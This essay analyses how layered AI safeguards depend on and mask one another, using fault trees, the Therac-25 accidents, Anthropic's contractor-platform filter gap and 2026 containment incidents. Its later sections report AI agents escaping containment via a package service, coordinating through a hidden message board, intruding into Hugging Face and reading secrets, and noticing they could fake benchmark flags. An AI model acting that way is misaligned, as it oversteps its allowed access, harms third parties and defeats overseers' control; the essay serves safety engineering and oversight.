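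**One safeguard can supply another's input.** Anthropic has two automated monitors for its internal use of models. One reads only the models' outputs. The other runs on a newer model, also reads the prompts, and examines everything the output monitor flags, plus some random samples. For tool use outside the common coding setups, the output monitor covers 5% of the outputs that include extended reasoning, and the newer monitor's random sample is 0.2%. If Anthropic dropped the output monitor to save computing power, the newer monitor's chance of examining a given bad action in that traffic could fall from about 5% to 0.2%, even though the newer monitor itself would be unchanged.

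Removing one safeguard can overload the next. Anthropic filters its monitors' findings before staff review them, which reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185 and leaves people around 50 cases a week to read. The filter also discards real problems, including more than half of them in two of Anthropic's tests. Someone might reasonably want to remove it for that reason, but the reviewers could then face about 185 times as many false alarms and would have to skim. A looser classifier causes the same problem on a smaller scale when it sends engineers more prompts, because people refuse fewer dangerous commands as a session goes on.

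A safeguard's miss rate is valid only for the mix of inputs used to measure it. In the version of the example where a tenth of dangerous commands are hard for both the classifier and the sandbox, the dangerous commands that reach the sandbox in daily use all come from that tenth, and the sandbox lets out 1 in 100 of them. If the company turns off the classifier, all 20 dangerous commands reach the sandbox. Most of them are easy, so it lets out only 1 in 1,000. The risk rises tenfold, from 0.2% to 2%, rather than the hundredfold expected from the original calculation.

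If the company's agent and its classifier come from the same base model, then when the agent wrongly classes a command as harmless, the classifier will often do the same. Shared tests can have a similar effect. If the company uses one set of test prompts to find and fix the weaknesses of both safeguards, neither is trained on whatever that set lacks.

A leak-free record in ordinary use is weak evidence that the company's sandbox works, because the classifier lets only about 0.2 dangerous commands reach it every six months. To show with 95% confidence that the sandbox lets out no more than 1 in 1,000 dangerous commands, the company would need to see it handle about 3,000 of them without a leak. Ordinary use would take 7,500 years to supply that many, so almost all the evidence has to come from the test team.

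### A dependency map for the coding agent

A dependency map shows on one page how the safeguards depend on one another. The company starts by listing its five safeguards and everything that two or more of them share, such as settings, models, accounts and log servers. Then, for each safeguard, it asks what would happen to each of the others if that one were removed. This makes 20 questions, few enough to answer in an afternoon.

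Suppose that the classifier and the agent do share a base model, and that the company's settings file includes a "debug mode" for tracking down faults. Debug mode turns off the classifier, opens the sandbox's network connection and stops the logging. The map might then look like this, with each arrow running from the thing that changes to the thing it affects:

```
SHARED PARTS
  Debug mode        -->  classifier, sandbox, log review   (switch)
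  Base model        -->  refusal training, classifier      (blind spot)

SAFEGUARDS
  Refusal training  -->  classifier                        (mix of cases)
  Classifier        -->  human approval                    (workload)
  Classifier        -->  sandbox                           (mix, evidence)
  Human approval    -->  classifier                        (evidence)
  Log review        -->  all the others                    (evidence)
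```

To assess a removal, the company finds the safeguard on the left of the map and follows its arrows to the safeguards that depend on it. The arrow from human approval leads to the classifier, whose miss rate would no longer be checked continuously. The arrows from the classifier lead to the engineers, who would get more prompts, and to the sandbox, whose record in daily use would no longer apply. No arrows lead from the sandbox because it acts last, so removing it leaves the other safeguards' sub-claims intact. But the map doesn't show how much each safeguard matters, and removing the sandbox would damage the top claim most.

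A map drawn from memory or from design documents contains only the dependencies that people already know about. Staff can make a better one by turning off each setting in a copy of the system and seeing what stops working. Dependencies that involve people are harder to find this way, since a test on a copy won't show an engineer getting tired.

### Fault trees and layers of protection

A fault tree is an established method that can test whether the dependencies on the map matter. It starts from an unwanted event and works down to its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it are necessary, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

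```
Agent damages a live system
 AND
  |-- Agent proposes a dangerous command
  |-- Command gets past the classifier and the sandbox
       OR
        |-- Debug mode is on
        |-- AND
             |-- Classifier misses the command
             |-- Sandbox lets it out
```

An analyst uses the tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that produce the event. One contains the dangerous command, the classifier's miss and the sandbox's leak, and is expected to cause 0.0002 accidents in six months. The other contains only the dangerous command and debug mode. If debug mode is on 0.1% of the time, a little over four hours in six months, and engineers don't refuse the commands, this combination adds an expected 0.02 accidents. That is a 2% risk, a hundred times the figure in the safety case.

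Fault trees handle shared switches well because an analyst can represent a switch as a definite event, which isn't possible for a shared blind spot. Reliability engineers often assume instead that a fixed fraction of each component's failures, called the beta factor, affects all similar components at once. With a beta factor of 10%, two components that each fail 1% of the time fail together at least 0.1% of the time, about the same as in the two-classifier example. But the 10% is an estimate, and the leaderboard results suggest that it could be far too low for language models.

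In layers-of-protection analysis, which the chemical industry uses, the analyst multiplies the frequency of an initiating event, such as a stuck valve, by the failure probability of each independent protection layer. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), published by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, states that a layer counts only if it can prevent the harm, does not depend on the initiating event or on any other counted layer, and can be audited. If a tank overflows because its level sensor has stuck, an alarm that uses the same sensor does not count.

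The initiating event for the coding agent is a dangerous command. The classifier shares a base model with the agent that proposed the command, so a strict analyst would give the classifier no credit. The sandbox alone leaves a risk of 2%. Engineers who refused nine in ten dangerous commands would reduce this to 0.2%, still twice the limit, while engineers who performed like Anthropic's testers would reduce it only to about 1.7%. The classifier and the sandbox also both depend on debug mode, so they could not count as separate layers even if the company changed the classifier's base model.

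A classifier that shares a base model with the agent surely catches something, just as Knight and Leveson's three-program votes did better than single programs, so the actual risk is probably below 2%. But the company doesn't know how far below, and under the rule, whoever wants to count the layer has to find out. The company could run the same dangerous commands past the agent, the classifier and the sandbox together and count how many get through all three. Showing with 95% confidence that no more than 1 in 10,000 get through would take about 30,000 varied commands without a single failure, which is expensive. Without such a test, giving the classifier no credit seems a better basis for a safety case than giving it full credit.

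### The gap on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms

Anthropic disclosed a dependency of this kind in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The company pays outside contractors to converse with its models and rate their answers, and uses the results in training. In May 2025, it began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers blocked nothing on the contractors' platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

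According to the report quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, traffic from the platforms carried a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anthropic therefore lost the evidence that would have shown the blocking was off. A dependency map would link the flag to both the blocking and the records, and the records to the people who review them.

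In this case, an exemption reached the wrong people. Any exemption relies on vetting and on the protection of access keys, and both failed. The vendors that employed the contractors did the vetting, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker it plans for. It thinks such an attacker could probably have been hired before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer, someone paid to try to get harmful answers. Separately, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, their access included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifier blocking their requests. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

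Anthropic could investigate the gap afterwards only because it had kept the raw transcripts, which the flag did not affect. It had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent during the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming by others, and 62 remained. Staff read all 62, plus a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a few conversations with both harmless and harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and building a weapon would take sustained help over weeks.

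That conclusion is probably right, but the review is weakest on red-teaming, the role in which Anthropic thought an attacker could have got in. The role would also have given that attacker an excuse for asking dangerous questions. Staff read fewer than a tenth of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, and finding nothing in a random 30 is compatible with a problem in as many as one in ten, or more than 30 in total. It is also unclear how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. It comes from the same developer as the safeguards it was standing in for, so it may share some of their blind spots.

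The gap was still open when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. That report rated the risk from known kinds of biological and chemical weapons as very low and did not treat the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk. In August, Anthropic corrected that rating to low. The August report adds that the discovery makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". This inference is right because whatever allowed one exemption to spread unnoticed for eleven months could have allowed others to do the same.

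A dependency map would have helped only if it covered the right system. A map of Anthropic's public service might have included the internal-use flag and its effect on the records, but an analyst using it would have assumed that the flag applied to a small number of staff. To find the gap, Anthropic would have had to list every route people use to reach its models and check which safeguards run on each one. The company should likewise draw a separate map of the coding agent for each group of users with different settings.

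*Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, an essay on an engineering blog, recommends that logging continue even when blocking is switched off, and that staff regularly send known harmful inputs through a filter to check that it reacts. Either measure would probably have exposed this fault early if it covered the contractors' traffic. Even counting the flags might have been enough. The review system received none from 133 million exchanges, whereas a working classifier that flagged only one exchange in a million would have produced 133, and red-teamers deliberately asking for harmful answers should have produced many more.

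## How a working safeguard can hide a broken one

The gap on the contractors' platforms went unnoticed because Anthropic had no records of what its classifiers were doing there. A company with excellent records can also miss a broken safeguard if another safeguard in front of it is working well. Suppose an update accidentally connects the coding agent's sandbox to the company's live systems. The classifier keeps blocking dangerous commands, so almost none reach the sandbox, and nobody finds out that the sandbox would no longer contain them. The open connection is a latent fault, one that is present but has had no visible effect, and the classifier is masking it. Some months later, engineers complain about false alarms, and the company loosens the classifier because it trusts the sandbox.

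Masking is easy to confuse with common-cause failure, in which one event, such as turning on debug mode, disables several safeguards at once. A common-cause failure can lead to harm while every safeguard is still officially in place. Masking requires only one broken safeguard, and most of the danger arrives when somebody removes the working one. One of the lessons OpenAI lists from the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is that security controls must be independent of one another. Independence helps against common causes but doesn't prevent masking. Two safeguards that share nothing can still hide each other's faults well, because each catches most of what the other lets through.

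A fault is hardest to notice in the last safeguard, which is also the one people usually cite when they argue for dropping the others. If the classifier breaks, the number of dangerous commands reaching the engineers and the sandbox rises, and anyone who counts them will see the change. A broken sandbox can go unnoticed because the earlier safeguards stop nearly all dangerous commands before they reach it.

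### The Therac-25 accidents

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs how this happened.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier built the Therac-20 with a French company. Both the Therac-20 and the Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, the machine fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, it could kill the patient.

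On the Therac-20, the computer was mostly a convenience, and the hardware could work without it. Separate circuits monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks kept the machine from operating until conditions were safe. For the Therac-25, AECL gave much of this work to the software and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection. Leveson and Turner saw this as part of a trend in which companies were deciding that hardware interlocks and backups were not worth the expense, or were putting more faith in software than in hardware.

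In March 1983, AECL carried out a safety analysis using a fault tree. It excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing, on a simulator and on treatment machines in the field, had reduced them. It also noted, correctly, that software does not wear out, and assumed that any computer errors would come from faulty components or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. The tree did include the event "computer selects wrong energy", but AECL gave it a probability of 1 in 100 billion without justifying the number. Yet nearly all the responsibility for safety rested on the software, as *The Therac-25 Incidents* points out.

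The first known overdose was in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. The patient probably received between 15,000 and 20,000 rads, when a typical single dose was about 200. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a small switch that reported the turntable's position. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they modified the mechanism and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. The third overdose followed in December 1985, in Yakima, Washington.

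Two more patients received overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986, and both died of their injuries. This time the hospital's physicist and the machine's operator worked out how to reproduce the fault. The operator had typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The screen showed the correction, but one part of the program did not register it, so the machine fired with a dangerous mixture of settings. It then stopped with an error code. Operators were used to harmless stoppages and could resume with a single key. In the March accident the operator did so, giving the patient a second dose.

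After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, investigated a recurring problem with the centre's Therac-20. Whenever a new class of students began to use the machine, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble would disappear for months. Borger found that the students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of corrections blew the fuses. The cause was the same software error as in Tyler, but the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

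The interlocks had masked the fault for years. The faulty part came before the interlocks, so it kept tripping them, and someone who investigated could have found the error before it hurt anyone. But AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the two machines shared these routines. AECL's field testing was also weak support for leaving programming errors out of the analysis, because on any machine with a full set of interlocks, a dangerous error would have blown a fuse at worst.

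Using a machine is also a poor substitute for testing it. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of Therac-25 users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they pressed him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone.

Masking does not explain all six accidents. The last one, again in Yakima, came from a different error. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program then skipped a check of the turntable's position. Leveson and Turner consider the individual coding errors less important than the decision to build a machine that depended on software for its safety. That seems right, since independent hardware of the kind AECL later added would have protected patients from both errors. Engineers haven't fully learned this lesson.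 Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. Such a backup can fail along with the program it is meant to guard against.

### The arithmetic of a hidden fault

Suppose that safeguards A and B each have a claimed miss rate of 1% and miss independently of each other. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that B does not work at all. This figure is not especially pessimistic, because if a safeguard breaks once every ten years on average and staff discover this only at a yearly test, it stays broken for about six months each time, or 5% of the time.

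B's expected miss rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or 5.95%. With A also in place, the expected miss rate is 1% of that, or about 0.06%. This is about six times the 0.01% the company would get from multiplying the claimed rates, but it is still small. If the company removes A, the expected miss rate rises to about 6%, not to the 1% that the safety case claims for B. This 6% is an average over a 95% chance that B misses 1% of dangerous inputs, as claimed, and a 5% chance that it misses all of them.

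A good safety record helps less than one might think. Suppose 100 dangerous inputs have arrived with both safeguards switched on, and none has caused harm. If B works, a record this clean has a probability of 99%. If B is dead, A must have caught all 100 by itself, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A clean record is therefore quite likely either way. By Bayes' rule, the chance that B is dead falls from 5% to

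(0.05 × 0.37) / (0.05 × 0.37 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 1.9%.

A single test case can do better if staff send it to B alone. If B catches it, B has not failed completely.

| Evidence about B | Chance that B is dead | Expected miss rate after removing A |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original estimate | 5% | 6.0% |
| 100 dangerous inputs without harm | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| The same record, but A misses only 1 in 1,000 | 4.6% | 5.5% |
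| One test case that B caught alone | 0% | 1.0% |

The better A is, the weaker a clean record is as evidence that B works, because A would have produced the same record without B. A longer record is more informative, and after 500 attempts without harm the chance that B doesn't work falls below 0.04%. But the example company's coding agent proposes only about 20 dangerous commands in six months, so 500 would take more than 12 years. Even then, most of the record would predate the latest software update, which could have broken B.

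One catch rules out total failure but not partial failure, and the smaller the share of dangerous inputs a faulty B misses, the more tests it takes to detect the fault. If the 5% chance is instead that B misses half of all dangerous inputs, one catch lowers it only to 2.6%, but ten catches in a row lower it to less than 0.01%. If a faulty B misses one input in ten, ten catches in a row still leave a 2% chance that it is faulty.

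A hidden fault can also undermine a safety case before anyone removes a safeguard. If there is a 5% chance that the example company's sandbox is wide open, the probability of an accident is about 0.9% even with the classifier running, which is nine times the limit. Like the original calculation, this doesn't count any protection from the engineers' approvals. Assuming again that the sandbox breaks once in ten years, testing it monthly instead of yearly would reduce the risk to just under the 0.1% limit, and testing it weekly would reduce it to about 0.04%. With yearly testing and no classifier, the risk is about 7%.

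Before a company removes a safeguard, it should test how well the remaining ones work with that safeguard switched off. Otherwise, it may not find out that one of them is broken until there is an accident.

### Ways to test one safeguard at a time

The simplest method is to test each safeguard alone in a copy of the system. For the coding agent, staff would turn off the classifier and the approval prompts and run known dangerous commands in the sandbox. The copy should contain decoys, such as a fake backup, because the commands will take effect if the sandbox is broken. The copy also needs an outer barrier that does not depend on the sandbox.

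A copy can differ from the live system in the setting that is broken, so planting test cases in the live system is also worthwhile. A planted test case looks dangerous but is harmless, and staff check whether the safeguard reacts to it. Anthropic tested people this way when it swapped a dangerous command into the testers' approval prompts. Safeguards late in the chain are harder to test because the earlier ones will stop the test case first. Inserting the test case after the classifier is safer than adding a flag that lets it skip the classifier. Such a flag is itself an exemption, and exemptions can spread far, as the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms did.

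Masking is easier to prevent when both safeguards are classifiers. The company can run both on every command and log both verdicts, even when one alone would have blocked the command. Each command that one classifier blocks then also tests the other. This takes some extra computing power. The method doesn't work for a sandbox, because the company can learn what a sandbox is able to contain only by actually running a command in it.

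Engineers also inject faults, meaning they break something deliberately to see what happens and whether anybody notices. Testing the sandbox alone shows only whether it holds. The company could stop the classifier for an hour in a copy of the system and see whether an alert goes off, and whether the agent halts or continues without the check. If the agent continues and nobody receives an alert, the company has found a fault that could otherwise stay hidden for months.

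Finally, the company can remove a safeguard in stages, starting with a few users and with projects where it can undo any damage. During the first stage, it can leave the classifier running without letting it block anything. This spares engineers the interruptions and lets the company compare the commands the classifier would have blocked with those the other safeguards stopped. A staged removal usually reveals common problems, such as engineers having too many prompts to read, but often misses rare ones. If the first stage covers 5% of the agent's work, it will include only about one dangerous command in six months, so the company needs planted test cases during this stage too.

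These methods find only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test. Leveson and Turner note that the Therac-25 accidents were unusual in having coding errors among their causes. Most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as omitting a situation that nobody planned for. If the people who wrote a classifier's rules also write its test cases, they will probably omit the same situations from both. Borger's students exposed the Therac-20's error because they typed in ways the designers had not expected, and a company could get similar help from new employees or outside testers.

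### How many clean trials are enough

Supporting a specific miss rate takes many more trials than ruling out a dead safeguard. If a safeguard's true miss rate is p, the chance of n trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. It falls to 5% when np is about 3. By this calculation, which statisticians call the rule of three, n trials without a miss give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 3/n.

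This is why the sandbox's claimed rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean trials, while a miss rate below 1% requires only about 300. If one miss occurs in n trials, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so a company would need about 4,700 trials to show a rate below 0.1%. The company also has to choose the number of trials beforehand. If staff fix the safeguard after a miss, they have changed what they are testing and should start again from zero.

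The rule assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of inputs as real use. Both assumptions are often false. If 3,000 test commands are slight variations on 30 basic ideas, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which would support only the claim that the miss rate is below 10%.

An attacker who adapts causes a worse problem. The rule of three bounds the share of randomly chosen inputs that get through, but an attacker does not choose at random. If the true miss rate is 0.1%, somebody who can try 1,000 different inputs has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. Once they find one, they can reuse it, and the safeguard's miss rate against them becomes 100%, although the original statistic was correct. A capable AI agent that keeps looking for ways around an obstacle causes much the same problem, even if it means no harm. Attackers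 also learn from each other, so a test result becomes less reliable with age even if the safeguard hasn't changed.

The rule of three is useful for accidental dangers, such as a coding agent that misunderstands a request to free disk space. Against an adversary, measuring the effort a skilled person needs to get past the safeguard is more informative.

### The UK AI Security Institute's example safety case

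*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on effort. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The safety case's top claim is that an AI assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a set threshold. It considers novices with less than $30,000 to spend.

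A hypothetical developer has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how much each member achieves in a given time. These results go into an "uplift model", which combines the time an attacker would need with estimates of how much time novices are willing to spend. The developer uses the model to estimate the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant, then subtracts the harm novices would cause without any assistant.

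The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing all safeguards at once is often impractical, so the developer tests some separately and combines the results. In its example, the developer tests account bans separately because constant bans would slow the red team down and make the results erratic. The main red team keeps its accounts, and whenever the system would have banned someone, the developer tells that person and adds time to their score. A second red team finds out how hard it is to get a new account, which determines how much time to add.

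This arrangement also gives the developer a first estimate of what would happen without bans. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tester needs 30 hours of work to get the harmful requests answered and would have received six bans along the way, each adding 20 hours. The total is 150 hours with bans and 30 without, so removing bans would cut the time an attack takes to a fifth. The 30-hour figure is probably too high, because the testers were still trying to avoid the time penalty. An attacker with no bans to fear could try riskier approaches and might finish sooner. A developer who wanted to drop bans would need to repeat the main test without the penalty.

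The example does less to prevent the remaining safeguards from masking each other's failures. The main test covers refusal training and the input and output classifiers together. If the output classifier had failed, good refusals and a good input classifier could still produce a reassuring result. That may be acceptable for a safety case about the complete system, since the test measures the protection users actually face. But the result cannot support a later decision to drop the input classifier to reduce delays.

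One of the safety case's main claims is that if the developer keeps the safeguards and follows its policies, the risk from the misuse in question stays below the threshold. A separate claim is that the safeguards will stay in place and remain effective throughout the deployment. Removing any safeguard for convenience makes this second claim false. The claim has no supporting sub-claims in the outline of the argument, although it seems to need at least as much evidence as the others. Regular tests of each safeguard alone would be a natural source of that evidence.

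Clymer and colleagues do allow for safeguards that fail suddenly. The developer must estimate the greatest risk that could develop over the next month if the safeguards stopped working, and be able to correct the deployment within that time. They describe the month as an arbitrary stand-in for the developer's real reaction time. The red team also continues its work after release, and the developer pays outsiders who report new ways around the safeguards. If the estimated risk approaches the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access. This continuing work is the best available answer to adaptive attackers because it updates the risk estimate as the attackers improve.

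### OpenAI's tests of its rebuilt containment

OpenAI has applied a similar approach to containment, where the adversary is the model itself. After the July intrusion, OpenAI redesigned the network controls around its higher-risk research so that a single compromise would not give a model internet access. On 20 September 2026, a model still got out during an ordinary search task in training, when it found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, quotes the company's admission that the incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions".

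The incident revealed a second latent fault. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer responded about three minutes later. But the mechanism that should have stopped the run automatically did not work as intended, according to *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced). Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the model's first unauthorised connection. An automatic stop is triggered only after a model breaks out and monitoring detects it, so good containment will hide a fault in the automatic stop. A drill with a false alarm on a harmless run would probably have exposed this fault.

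OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and done more red-teaming. It moved their training to an offline environment, where they practise searching and browsing on stored copies of web pages. Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI published an account of the new containment and its tests on 23 October.

For the tests, OpenAI used teams of AI agents running on its strongest models, including the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an internal research model. The agents processed hundreds of billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) lists their goals as reaching the live internet, crossing internal security boundaries and communicating between environments that should have been isolated. OpenAI told the agents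 to look for weaknesses and gave some of them source code and technical documentation.

Several of these choices help expose masked faults. A model on a normal task has little reason to attack a boundary, and its training and the monitoring may stop it before it gets far. An agent told to break through tests the boundary itself. Supplying the source code makes the test stricter, because the boundary can no longer hold just by being hard to understand. In most of the tests of communication between isolated environments, OpenAI also told the agents what kind of route to try or how to encode the messages. These results are weak evidence of how often a model would try this unprompted, but they show whether the boundary would hold if one did.

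The agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that gave the training infrastructure limited internet access. OpenAI fixed software, tightened network restrictions, added monitoring, and worked with the maintainers of several open-source projects to repair flaws in their code. Most of the routes between isolated environments were slow and hard to exploit, but the number of services affected strongly suggests that the lack of earlier incidents was poor evidence that they were secure.

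It is harder to say how much safer the system is now. A long list of repaired faults shows that the search was thorough, but also that there was a lot to find, and some faults probably remain. The best sign of progress would be a second search, at least as intensive, that found nothing serious. Ideally, some of the searchers would not be OpenAI's models or staff. 机器之心 reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August and found flaws that could have let hundreds of recent actions bypass it. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not checked the repairs.

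Shared blind spots are a problem for a classifier, but they can be an advantage when AI models are used as testers. If a red-teaming agent has the same blind spots as the model inside the sandbox, that model will probably overlook the same routes out that the agent does. This holds only while the tester is at least as capable as the model it stands in for, so each stronger model needs new tests. OpenAI has made high-compute red-teaming part of the safety argument for its future frontier training and evaluation, and in August it was already developing automated tests that would continuously attack its boundaries.

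## The 2026 tests in which models ran with safeguards off

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their hacking ability and into Hugging Face, which led the company to rebuild its containment. OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to measure what the models could do. That summer, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic also disclosed that models had acted against real people or organisations during such tests. The testers didn't switch safeguards off mainly for convenience, but they relied on the same claim as people who do, that the remaining safeguards would be enough.

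### The argument behind such a test

The companies' accounts of the incidents don't include a written safety case for these tests, but their explanations imply an argument like this:

1. A test can show how dangerous a model is only if the safeguards that would stop it are off.
2. Containment will keep whatever the model does inside the test environment.
3. If containment fails, monitoring will reveal it in time for staff to prevent serious harm.
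4. The model will work on its task and won't attack anything else.
5. The test is therefore safe enough to run.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company runs hacking tests without its usual safeguards to find out what the underlying model can do, and that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

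In the longer version, outsiders come to harm only if the model strays from its task, containment fails and monitoring is too slow. These failures are not independent, so the argument is less robust than it looks. A model that strays is also the one most likely to test the containment, and the better it is at hacking, the more likely it is to get through. The claim that containment will hold is also somewhat circular, because containment has to hold against the ability the test is meant to measure. If the developer already knew the limits of that ability, it would have little need for the test. Evidence that a sandbox held an earlier model therefore becomes weaker with each more capable model.

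### How the Hugging Face incident unfolded

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes tens of thousands of agents running in parallel, some of them for days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

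The agents had no direct internet connection, but they got out through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. At Hugging Face, they gained administrator-level access to part of the company's systems and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates that matter for the safety argument:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent tries to reach the internet through the package service and fails |
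| 26 May | Agents succeed, and around this time an internal team notices forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator rights over the service |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the run, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After the service crashes, responders discover the compromise and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume with a rebuilt service |
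| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |

### Which safeguards the test needed off

The need to measure the models' ability justified switching off the classifiers that block hacking. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI gave the same reason for leaving off its deployment safeguards for long-running models in general, saying that the test was about hacking. But some of the missing safeguards serve other purposes. The agents ran without the production system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model to stay within bounds, and without the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions. The monitor that reads a model's reasoning was not running either, which OpenAI's chief scientist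 attributed to underestimating the model.

The automatic reviewer might have lowered an honest score by blocking legitimate attacks on the assigned target. The monitor probably wouldn't have, and the system prompt probably wouldn't have either, because a model told to attack only its target can still attack it.

These safeguards might even have improved the measurement. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scoring did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so any agent could have earned full marks by cheating. The agents held back only because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly believed that a scorer would examine their records. If they had cheated, a test meant to show the most a model can do could have credited them with successes they hadn't achieved.

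### When OpenAI should have reopened the argument

The claim that containment would hold was false by 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, and someone at OpenAI had seen evidence against it. Ideally, OpenAI would then have reopened the safety case for every test that relied on the package service. But the early signs came from training runs, and the team that noticed them may not have known which hacking tests depended on the same service.

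That defence no longer works for 27 June, when OpenAI's responders traced an alert about agents scanning the network to an ExploitGym run. They found that the agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way through the network, which was direct evidence that the test's containment was failing. The alert alone would have been easy to dismiss during a hacking test. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, an account by a company that runs such tests for AI developers, points out that existing monitors flag most of what a model legitimately does in them. Continuing without a new argument was therefore defensible until 27 June at the latest, which left two weeks to prevent the intrusion.

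OpenAI responded more forcefully on 5 July, taking the service offline, revoking the agents' credentials, rebuilding the service and blocking the routes it knew about. The tests resumed two days later. OpenAI had repaired a fault, but it doesn't seem to have reconsidered the claim. By then it knew that its agents could find previously unknown flaws in this service, and closing the known ones did not show that there were no others. Before resuming, it needed new evidence, such as a supervised attempt to break out through the rebuilt service, or a temporary safeguard to make up for the weakness. Live monitoring would have been an obvious choice. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

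The people deciding in July also lacked information the company had. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board on 5 and 6 July, although responders had found it on 27 June. A safety case with a named owner would have given the responders someone to report it to. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

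The delay in fixing the containment probably also changed the model, and may have taught it to look for ways out. According to OpenAI, the July agents that set up a new message board ran on a model it had trained while the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed.

### Monitoring that noticed a later attack

OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the intrusion at Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July came eight days after the intrusion began, and it concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. By then, Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its systems and announced it publicly. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face about the announcement on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. The companies connected the two attacks on 20 July, when they found they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

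The response on 19 July was also slow compared with the agents. According to OpenAI's timeline, the alert came at 12:03 and the first steps to stop the runs came at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a store in OpenAI's cloud systems. At Hugging Face, they had gone from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The claim about monitoring could be true only if someone noticed, understood and stopped the activity within a few hours. The safety argument should have specified a time limit like this, because an alert that arrives after the damage can help an investigation but doesn't show that the test is safe.

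### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

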